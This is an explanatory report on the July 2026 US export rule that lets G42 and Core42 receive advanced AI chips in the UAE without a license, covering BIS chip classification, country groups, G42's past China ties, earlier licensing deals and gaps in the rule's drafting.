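# The license-free AI chip window for G42 and Core42 under the July 2026 US export rule

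## The two companies and the export rules that apply to them

Since 10 July 2026, a US export rule has let two Abu Dhabi technology companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, receive the most powerful American AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without a license. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to BIS to keep their approval. The rule does not define "U.S. companies".

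G42 is a holding company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018, with businesses in data centers, cloud computing, data analytics and AI models. American officials were slow to trust it with chips because of its past ties to China. Its legal name is Group 42 Holding Ltd, and its entry in the rule also names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology LLC.

Core42 sells the group's cloud services and AI computing. *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as a G42 subsidiary, but BIS gave it a separate entry as Core42 Technology Projects LLC. Core42's chief executive is Talal Al Kaissi, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

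### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* explains that an item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR however many times its owners resell it abroad. That principle does not cover the usual case here, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the AI chips that Nvidia designs in California, and a server built around them can go from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi without entering the United States.

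BIS regulates those chips through its *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, which extend the EAR to foreign goods derived from American technology. The advanced computing version applies only to controlled types of chips and computers, and a chip can have the required American link in either of two ways. First, its design may make it the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Second, the factory that makes it may have a "major component" (equipment essential to production, including testing equipment) that is the direct product of listed American technology or software. Leading chip factories have a lot of such equipment, so in practice an advanced AI chip is very likely to meet at least one of these conditions.

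The advanced-computing rule also has a destination test. In the text that BIS dated November 2024, the rule covered chips bound for certain country groups, which then included the UAE, and chips bound anywhere for companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS has since extended the rule to all destinations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 BIS rule kept this worldwide scope. The extension matters for G42 because the July rule moved the UAE out of the country group that had brought it under the older wording. Under that wording, the advanced-computing rule would no longer have covered a Taiwanese-made chip bound for G42, and BIS would have had little to permit or forbid.

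An item that is subject to the EAR does not always need a license. That depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. It also has to move in one of the ways the regulations recognize:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A server that goes from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi is normally one of these.
- A transfer (in-country) need not involve a shipment. BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines it as "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country.

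Whoever moves the chips must get any required license. For most chips that is the seller, so G42's permission mainly benefits Nvidia and the server makers. But if G42 gave servers to another Emirati company, that would be an in-country transfer, and G42 would be responsible for it.

In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that view, a customer who used chips in an Abu Dhabi data center over a network was not receiving an export. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position.

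### Which chips BIS controls

BIS keeps a catalog of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each kind an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. Other entries have paragraphs ending in ".z", which cover products that contain a 3A090 chip but that BIS would list anyway for another reason, such as encryption. Together these make up the "advanced computing items" that G42 and Core42 may receive.

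Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on one number, its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

A chip's TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all its processing units. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the operations-per-second figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

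Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from getting under the limit by quoting speed at a convenient precision. BIS's example is a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which scores 600 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores the same. If a chip supports several precisions with different scores, the highest score counts.

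The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. (Only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area.) It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in quantity to match a large one. The two numbers combine as follows:

| Entry | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
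| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Three hypothetical data-center chips that all score 2,000 can be classified differently because their silicon areas differ. A chip with 300 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a, although its score is far below 4,800. With 500 square millimeters, the density is 4 and the chip falls under 3A090.b. With 800 square millimeters, the density is 2.5 and the chip falls under neither paragraph. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are also outside both paragraphs if they score below 4,800, which excludes many gaming cards. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but its regional-stability license requirement applies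 only to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, not to the UAE.

The Nvidia H200, a data-center processor that BIS names in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is one example. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only dense calculation, which doesn't use the shortcut. The H200's dense performance is half the listed figure, 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a score of 15,832. The score is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The H200 therefore scores more than three times the 3A090.a threshold, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score higher still. Any chip that an AI company would want for training a large model falls well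 within 3A090.a, so the finer distinctions in the table matter mostly for less powerful chips.

### Licenses, license exceptions and license-free treatment

BIS grants an individual license for a particular transaction after an application. An application for AI chips must include a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the total TPP of the goods, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS then generally limits the license to the quantity on the order. A company that buys chips this way gets them in fixed lots, and each new lot requires a new application, which the government can refuse, delay or approve with conditions.

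A license exception excuses a transaction from a license requirement if it meets set conditions, so the exporter need not apply for a license. The exception that comes up most often for the UAE is License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission to ship many sensitive items to trusted recipients. Exporters who use STA must meet its terms and keep records.

License-free treatment goes further than a license exception because it removes the license requirement itself. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes G42 and Core42's chip permission as one to receive items "without a license or license exception". The two companies do not have the STA license exception, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out, so their permission covers only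 advanced computing items.

BIS itself blurred the distinction by using "license-free access" in the preamble to the July rule for both chips and goods that move under STA. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says that press coverage made the same mistake, and that the rule widens exceptions and does not remove license requirements. That description is correct for satellites and military goods but too strong for chips, since the amended regulation states that "a license is not required" when every relevant party is an approved one.

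Approval for license-free treatment under the July rule does not override Part 744 of the EAR, according to the Federal Register text. Part 744 requires licenses based on the buyer or the intended use, whatever the item's classification. It covers, for instance, weapons programs and companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of restricted parties.

### Country Groups and the parties to a shipment

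BIS sorts countries into groups and bases many of its rules on them. A country can belong to several groups. Countries in A:5 get the most generous license exceptions. The D groups cover countries that concern the US government: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Until July, the UAE was in D:3 and D:4. The July rule removed it from both and added it to A:5.

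On its own, that move would have opened the UAE to AI chips for everybody. At that time, a 3A090.a chip formally needed a license for every destination, a requirement that the November 2026 rule replaced with requirements for particular countries, as Morrison Foerster reports. But the Federal Register text explains that BIS was enforcing the requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or the related group A:6, and for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The UAE had been subject to enforcement because it was in D:4. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the 3A090.a requirement for the UAE, and it named the UAE in the regulation for 3A090.b. Under the July rule, a company in Dubai that is not on BIS's list of approved recipients still needs a license for its chips, although the UAE now belongs to the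 most favored group.

That list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, and it applies to two roles in a transaction. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods, and the end user is the party abroad that finally uses them. They are often the same company, and neither is a freight forwarder or other go-between. A chip can enter the UAE license-free only if the ultimate consignee and all the end users are approved. If half the servers in a shipment to a G42 warehouse are for an unlisted Emirati bank to install in its own building, the bank is an end user and the shipment needs a license.

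An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company's question under section 748.3(c) of the EAR. Companies have ordinarily requested one to find out how the regulations apply to something they plan to do, and BIS gave its 2009 position on cloud computing in an advisory opinion. Under the July rule, companies also request one to join Supplement No. 8. G42 and Core42 will do the same if they have not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 and want to stay on the list.

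## How G42 got American chips before July 2026

The license requirement that BIS lifted for G42 in July 2026 dated from October 2023. That month the Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, so American exporters needed a license to ship them there, according to Freifeld in *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments*. The UAE fell under the requirement because it was in Country Group D:4. A companion requirement, in force from 17 November 2023, covered companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they operated.

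G42 could still install controlled chips in its Emirati data centers, but only if the seller obtained a license. It could also use such chips inside the United States, where no export takes place. It did this through Cerebras, a Californian chip company in which it had invested. By February 2024 Cerebras had built the first of nine AI supercomputers, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hoped to double the capacity of the two companies' California machine by April, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Because BIS did not treat cloud access as an export, G42's engineers could in principle run models on that machine from Abu Dhabi.

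### Ties to Chinese companies

G42's ties to China made it an awkward applicant for such licenses. It had invested in Chinese technology through 42XFund, a $10 billion fund it launched in 2022 with headquarters in Shanghai, according to EnterpriseAM. By March 2023 the fund had bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). Huawei, a Chinese technology company that Washington had blacklisted, had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centers, Fortune (2023) reported. G42 also had links to the Chinese genomics company BGI, and BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023.

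In November 2023 the New York Times published a long report on these relationships. Within weeks Xiao announced that G42 would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (quoted in Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). The promise covered new equipment. The Huawei machines already in G42's data centers came up only later, in the negotiations over Microsoft's investment.

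On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher (2024), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask the department to consider G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates for the Entity List. A listing could have required a license for American goods far more ordinary than AI chips. Gallagher alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He also alleged that Xiao belonged to a network of firms that supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses. One of them was Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter, where Xiao had held leadership positions. Gallagher based his claims about the network on documents that the committee had reviewed but he did not reproduce, and he cited news reports for much of the rest.

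G42 denied the allegations on 11 January and called a worldwide network of partnerships "standard practice among global technology companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). A month later, Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had divested all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China. Gallagher welcomed the sale.

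Bloomberg (2024) reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that an Abu Dhabi investment firm called Lunate had taken over the management of 42XFund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate and G42 both belong to the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman and controlling shareholder. If the report is right, Sheikh Tahnoon kept control of the fund after G42 gave it up. Whether that counts as a divestment depends on whether the US was worried about the company or its owner. Pentagon officials doubted that G42 was committed to a full exit, according to EnterpriseAM.

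The most serious allegation became public only in October 2025. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* cites a Financial Times report that American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei. China allegedly used the technology to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, and two of the newspaper's sources said it included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The Financial Times could not tell whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes the technology as American, but Middle East Eye's account does not.

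These allegations remain unproved, and none of them describes G42 passing restricted AI chips to a Chinese affiliate, which is what BIS licenses are meant to prevent. Gallagher warned of a significant risk that American hardware would end up with G42's Chinese affiliates, and the missile report concerns software and other technology. The investments and the Huawei equipment are much better established, since G42 acknowledged them when it promised to end them.

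### Microsoft's investment and a new kind of approval

By the time of Gallagher's letter, G42 had already reached a private understanding with the Biden administration. In 2023 it told the Commerce Department it would scale back its presence in China, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). A public deal followed in April 2024, when Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the companies said they would support a $1 billion fund for developers.

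Alongside the investment, Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Microsoft's announcement also describes the agreement as binding but does not reproduce its terms, so it is unclear from the announcement what G42 would have to do if Microsoft found a breach, or whether either government could enforce the terms.

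G42 also reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said this was why the administration liked the deal. According to Lim, he called "the effort to work with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei" a positive development. His comments support G42's account that it was moving away from Huawei, but they do not confirm that it had removed all the Huawei hardware.

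The investment did not exempt G42 from the chip rules. In the second phase of the deal, Microsoft planned to provide G42 with chips and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. This phase required licenses from the US government. On 11 July 2024, three days after Bloomberg's report on Lunate, the Republican chairmen of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked the administration for a classified briefing before the second phase went ahead.

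Later in 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User program to foreign data centers. Ordinarily each American supplier needed a license to ship to a data center. Under the program a data center could apply once, and if BIS approved it, suppliers could ship chips to it under a general authorization. BIS promised to review each applicant's safeguards rigorously, and American officials would work with the host government. The program suited a company like G42, which owned data centers and wanted chips from several makers, but suppliers still needed individual licenses to ship to a data center until BIS approved it.

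### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration replaced this regional approach with a worldwide one for the most powerful chips. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, though companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. According to Covington, the rule required a license for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, for every destination. It also extended the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule worldwide. The weaker 3A090.b chips stayed under the older regional requirement.

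The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers. The most trusted could receive unlimited chips, countries of concern could receive none, and those in between, including the UAE, had caps. If the rule had taken full effect, G42 would have competed with every other buyer in the UAE for chips under the country's cap.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date and on the eve of President Trump's visit to the UAE, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. As Covington points out, BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule when the UAE's status changed in July 2026. For more than a year, the regulations therefore contained a worldwide license requirement that exporters could mostly ignore.

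BIS kept enforcing the pre-2025 license requirement for countries in D:4, so exporters to the UAE still had to comply with it. The Senate Banking Democrats list the end of the Diffusion Rule among the administration's favors to the UAE, and it did remove the prospect of a cap. But G42 was back under the October 2023 system, in which a seller needed a license for each order. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that even then, "the chips did not flow."

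On 13 May 2025, BIS announced another policy that affected how G42 could use chips once it had them. A seller might need a license if it knew, or had reason to know, that a buyer would use advanced chips to train an AI model for a customer headquartered in China, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy did not ban serving Chinese cloud customers, but it gave chip sellers a reason to ask G42 who its customers were.

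### What the two governments agreed in May 2025

During Trump's visit the United States and the UAE announced a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The public text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, runs to four short paragraphs, with these commitments:

- The United States would "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt AI data center within a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.
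- The project would meet "robust US security standards".
- The two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.
- They would set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress.

The text does not specify a number of chips or the security standards, and it does not mention G42 or any other company. The figures usually attached to the deal come from the press. In the most common version, the UAE could buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to data centers and projects under American management. Middle East Eye gives that split. The Senate Banking Democrats, who call the arrangement preliminary, give the same 20% share for G42, citing a Reuters story that relied on unnamed sources. Neither government had to put those figures in the published framework, and a chip exporter could not have relied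 on them to ship anything, because the framework did not amend the export regulations.

Licenses were slow to follow. In October 2025 several news organizations reported that Washington had approved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips for the UAE, but the first license included none for G42, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Middle East Eye. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that American officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access. The working group first met on 26 March 2026, ten months after the agreement, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

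### The authorization for 35,000 chips

In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell-generation chips, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the decision to 19 November 2025. The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit applied to computing power and that G42 could therefore have chosen a different mix of chips with the same total.

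The ceiling was low compared with G42's plans. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, a tenth the size of the 1-gigawatt facility in the framework. The ceiling was about a third of the 100,000 chips G42 had reportedly hoped to receive every year.

Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It added that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open at the time of the announcement. According to Just Security, the department reportedly held the approval back until it had pressed the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The approval covered a fixed quantity of chips, under conditions that BIS could monitor, and G42 would need another approval to buy more.

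The first confirmation of a delivery came six months later, in May 2026. According to the UAE Embassy, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way. He gave no number, and Just Security found that only this first batch had reached G42 before the July rule. Part of G42's 2025 allowance was therefore apparently still undelivered when the license-free window opened.

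### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps American chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of physical, technical and staffing controls around the computers that hold them. According to G42, guards, locks and login controls restrict who can reach the machines in person or over a network. The company says it screens personnel before authorizing them, monitors and logs activity continuously, and separates the regulated systems from others. It also says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Organizations select the controls in the catalog that suit their systems, so following its principles is a weaker claim than passing an audit against a specified list.

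In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), Al Otaiba promised that the RTE would involve regular audits, third-party validations and "active oversight by both nations' governments". He did not name the auditor or say whether anyone would publish the results, and G42's description of the RTE does not name an auditor either. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the two governments. After the November 2025 authorization, it also said that the RTE had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, in a press release that appears in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. It did not say that BIS itself had certified the RTE, and Commerce's own statement on the chips does not mention the RTE.

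The working group's meeting in March 2026 provides better evidence of American approval. The State Department said afterward that the RTE was already operational and that both sides regarded it as a "gold-standard framework", according to The National. It also linked the RTE to the supply of chips, reaffirming the UAE's continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The endorsement deserves some weight because the US government knew more than it published, but it does not let outsiders check the controls.

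In February 2026 G42 announced an addition it called a common operating picture, which would verify the location of each regulated chip and show who was using it and for what. G42 also intended to use cryptography to track computing work at the level of tokens, the small units of text or other data that an AI model processes. In principle, this could reveal whether a forbidden customer is using a chip that never left its rack, which counting servers cannot do.

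Accounts differ on how far the system had got. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that it was a pilot for a possible voluntary model (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). A month later the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy also calls it a pilot but says, in the present tense, that it tracks every token and workload. The cautious descriptions are probably more accurate for the first half of 2026. The Senate Banking Democrats object to the arrangement itself, because it lets a company with a large interest in buying American chips help define the standard by which Washington would judge it.

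### The position on the eve of the July rule

On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified whether its November 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese parents still applied to the most powerful chips. The requirement was originally in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the end-use controls. The Diffusion Rule moved the part covering those chips into section 742.6, inside a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too.

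The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to such companies anywhere in the world, unless one of a few license exceptions applied. A seller in California could ship to a German-owned data center in Germany without a license but needed one to ship to a Chinese-owned data center next door. BIS allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using and servicing chips they already had.

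The guidance had little immediate effect in the UAE, where every buyer of advanced chips already needed a license. Despite G42's past investments in China, the guidance did not treat it as a Chinese company, because the test was where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. A Chinese cloud company's Dubai subsidiary, however, would need a license even if the UAE left D:4.

On 9 July 2026, the day before the new rule took effect, the UAE was in Country Group B as well as D:3 and D:4. According to the Federal Register text, Group B made certain license exceptions available for less sensitive goods. For advanced AI chips, G42 had its conditional allowance of up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents, and its supplier would have had to return to BIS for approval of a larger order. The US government could also attach conditions to each license. According to Just Security, it had used such conditions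 to limit Chinese customers' remote access to data centers in the UAE.

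## What the July 2026 rule lets G42 and Core42 receive

BIS lifted the chip license requirement for G42 and Core42 in a final rule that took effect four days before publication, with no public comment period, as the Export Control Reform Act allows. The rule also covers drones, satellites and military goods. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its progress in building its own export control system.

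### A better country group, but not for chips

The UAE's removal from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 mostly affects the defense trade. For example, an American company can now use the license exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a trade fair in the UAE, which it could not do before July. BIS also dropped certain restrictions on American support for Emirati missile and drone programs. The license requirements stayed, so a drone part that needed a license in June still needs one unless an exception applies. BIS expected the wider exceptions to reduce license applications by about 50 a year.

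A:5 membership would normally also have made License Exception STA available to buyers across the country. BIS prevented this with a list of approved recipients, as it did for AI chips. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) describes the benefits of A:5 status as limited to "explicitly approved entities".

### The approved recipients

Supplement No. 8 lists three classes of recipient. The table follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* as of late August 2026.

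| Approved recipient | AI chips and servers license-free | License Exception STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology LLC) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027, absent notice from BIS |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |

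BIS excluded state-owned corporations, and the contractors and grantees of government agencies, from the government class. A supplier can therefore ship chips to the Ministry of Defense's own computer center without a license, but needs one if the ministry hires an unlisted Emirati firm to take delivery of the chips and run them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is also not on the list, although BIS promised to favorably review license applications involving it.

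### Testing a shipment

An exporter first has to classify the goods. BIS approved G42 and Core42 for advanced computing items "consistent with" two paragraphs of section 742.6 of the EAR, referred to below as paragraphs (A) and (B). Paragraph (A) covers the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a, and the computers that contain them. Paragraph (B) covers the weaker 3A090.b chips and the computers that contain them.

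Both paragraphs also list software and technology for the same products, so read literally, the permission covers some of the technical information behind the hardware too. But it may be narrower than "license-free" suggests, because the two paragraphs belong to the EAR's regional stability controls, and BIS also requires licenses for other reasons. Some AI servers are also on the control list for their encryption, and a seller would have to check separately that those controls don't require a license.

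The ultimate consignee has to be on the list. BIS distinguishes it from the purchaser, who buys the items for delivery to the ultimate consignee, and from the intermediate consignee, such as a bank or freight agent, neither of which has to be listed. An unlisted investment fund could apparently pay for servers, provided that G42 received and used them. The supplement confirms this expressly only for STA shipments, but the test for chips does not mention purchasers or intermediate consignees.

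Every end user must also be on the list. The approved parties can belong to different classes, so G42 could receive servers that it will share with Microsoft or an Emirati ministry.

A shipment that meets all these conditions can still need a license under Part 744 because of its use or its buyer. If BIS put G42 on the Entity List, as Mike Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to consider in 2024, the resulting license requirement would apply even though the company is on Supplement No. 8.

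The seller can't avoid these checks by staying ignorant. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that General Prohibition 10 still applies. This rule bars a company from dealing in an item when the company knows that a violation has happened or is going to happen, and "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly likely. A chip maker with good reason to think that G42 will pass servers to an unlisted company can't rely on G42's assurance that it will not.

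### Weaker wording for the stronger chips

BIS wrote the exemption for approved recipients into the regulation for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones. Paragraph (B), which covers the weaker chips, now names the UAE in its license requirement but exempts shipments in which the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list of approved recipients.

Paragraph (A) had no such exception. *Regional stability*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), shows that in June 2026 the paragraph required a license for the strongest chips "to or within any destination worldwide", a requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. The July rule did not change this. Read alone, paragraph (A) still required a license to send an Nvidia H200 to G42 after 10 July, just as it did for Germany.

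In the preamble, BIS said it would keep enforcing paragraph (A) for the UAE except when the ultimate consignee and all end users are approved. Under Supplement No. 8, the listed companies may receive items license-free consistent with paragraphs (A) and (B). Covington concludes that BIS appears to intend the same exemption for both kinds of chip.

That is surely what BIS meant, and a seller can rely on more than a promise of leniency because the supplement is part of the regulations. The drafting is still poor. The phrase "consistent with" paragraph (A) refers to a paragraph that exempted nobody. For the weaker chips, the regulation states the condition that *all* end users must be approved, but for the stronger ones BIS stated it only in the preamble, which explains a rule without amending the code. A seller might therefore argue that G42 could receive H200s for joint use with an unlisted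 partner. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the seller would be outside BIS's announced policy and subject to a worldwide license requirement with no exception for the sale.

The gap matters because nearly every chip G42 would want for training large models falls under paragraph (A). BIS rewrote that paragraph in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

### Limits of the two entries

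The safer reading of the rule is that BIS approved only three legal entities: Group 42 Holding Ltd, G42 Cloud Technology LLC and Core42. Under that reading, any other company in the group has to apply for its own approval or have its suppliers apply for licenses. G42's entry in the supplement reads "Group 42 Holding Ltd d/b/a/ G42, including G42 Cloud Technology LLC", and a lawyer for another subsidiary could argue that "including" introduces an example and that the entry covers the whole group. But BIS gave Core42 its own entry although it is a G42 subsidiary, which would have been pointless if G42's entry already covered the whole group. BIS also added the words "as well as their subsidiaries" for the eight American companies, and in the preamble it extended approval to subsidiaries only for companies with headquarters in the United States.

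Neither entry caps the quantity. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Under the July rule, G42 could order ten times that number, and the limits would be money, electricity and Nvidia's production. BIS wrote that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it specified no number or mechanism for this.

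The supplement also has no security conditions. It does not require G42 to keep the chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, report where they are or screen the people who use them. G42 may have promised the US government all of this in unpublished documents.

The older chips differ because G42 received them under a license with conditions. In its advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) said that a license's access restrictions still apply after the buyer uses the computer in a cloud. It made an exception for one kind of restriction where a cloud pools many machines and nobody can tell which one a customer is using. If BIS still holds that view, G42 may have similar chips in the same building, with binding limits on who can log in to the older ones but none in the published rule for the newer ones.

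The lack of STA makes it harder for G42 to equip its data centers. BIS said it gave STA to the American companies partly so they could bring security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, to their sites in the UAE. Microsoft can import such a camera under STA, but a supplier to G42 needs a license or another exception, even if the camera will guard license-free chips.

Eligibility for STA can also remove a foreign investor's duty to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States before certain deals involving sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis. The UAE government may benefit from this, but G42 and Core42 do not.

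The permission covers only the UAE, so a G42 data center in another country depends on the rules for that country. BIS left the address column blank for both companies, so the entries do not tie them to a particular campus in the UAE. A note to the table lets the companies receive items at any of their Emirati addresses, but it mentions only items under STA, which neither company has. BIS presumably meant the note to cover chips as well.

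### Does a cloud customer count as an end user?

Core42 sells computing power to other organizations, and BIS did not address in the July rule whether these cloud customers are "end users" of the chips. If they are, Core42 could use its license-free chips to serve only the other parties on Supplement No. 8.

The best evidence that a cloud customer is not an end user is BIS's definition of an end user as the person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" the items. A cloud customer may use a chip without receiving it. In the 2009 opinion, BIS likewise reasoned that a cloud provider ships nothing to its customer and so doesn't need to ask about the customer's nationality.

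The *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which updated BIS's earlier opinions, still describes the cloud provider as the party that "will use these items" to train models for somebody else. But it also warns that the end user can change while the chips are already in the provider's possession. BIS did not explain how much control a customer must have before that happens.

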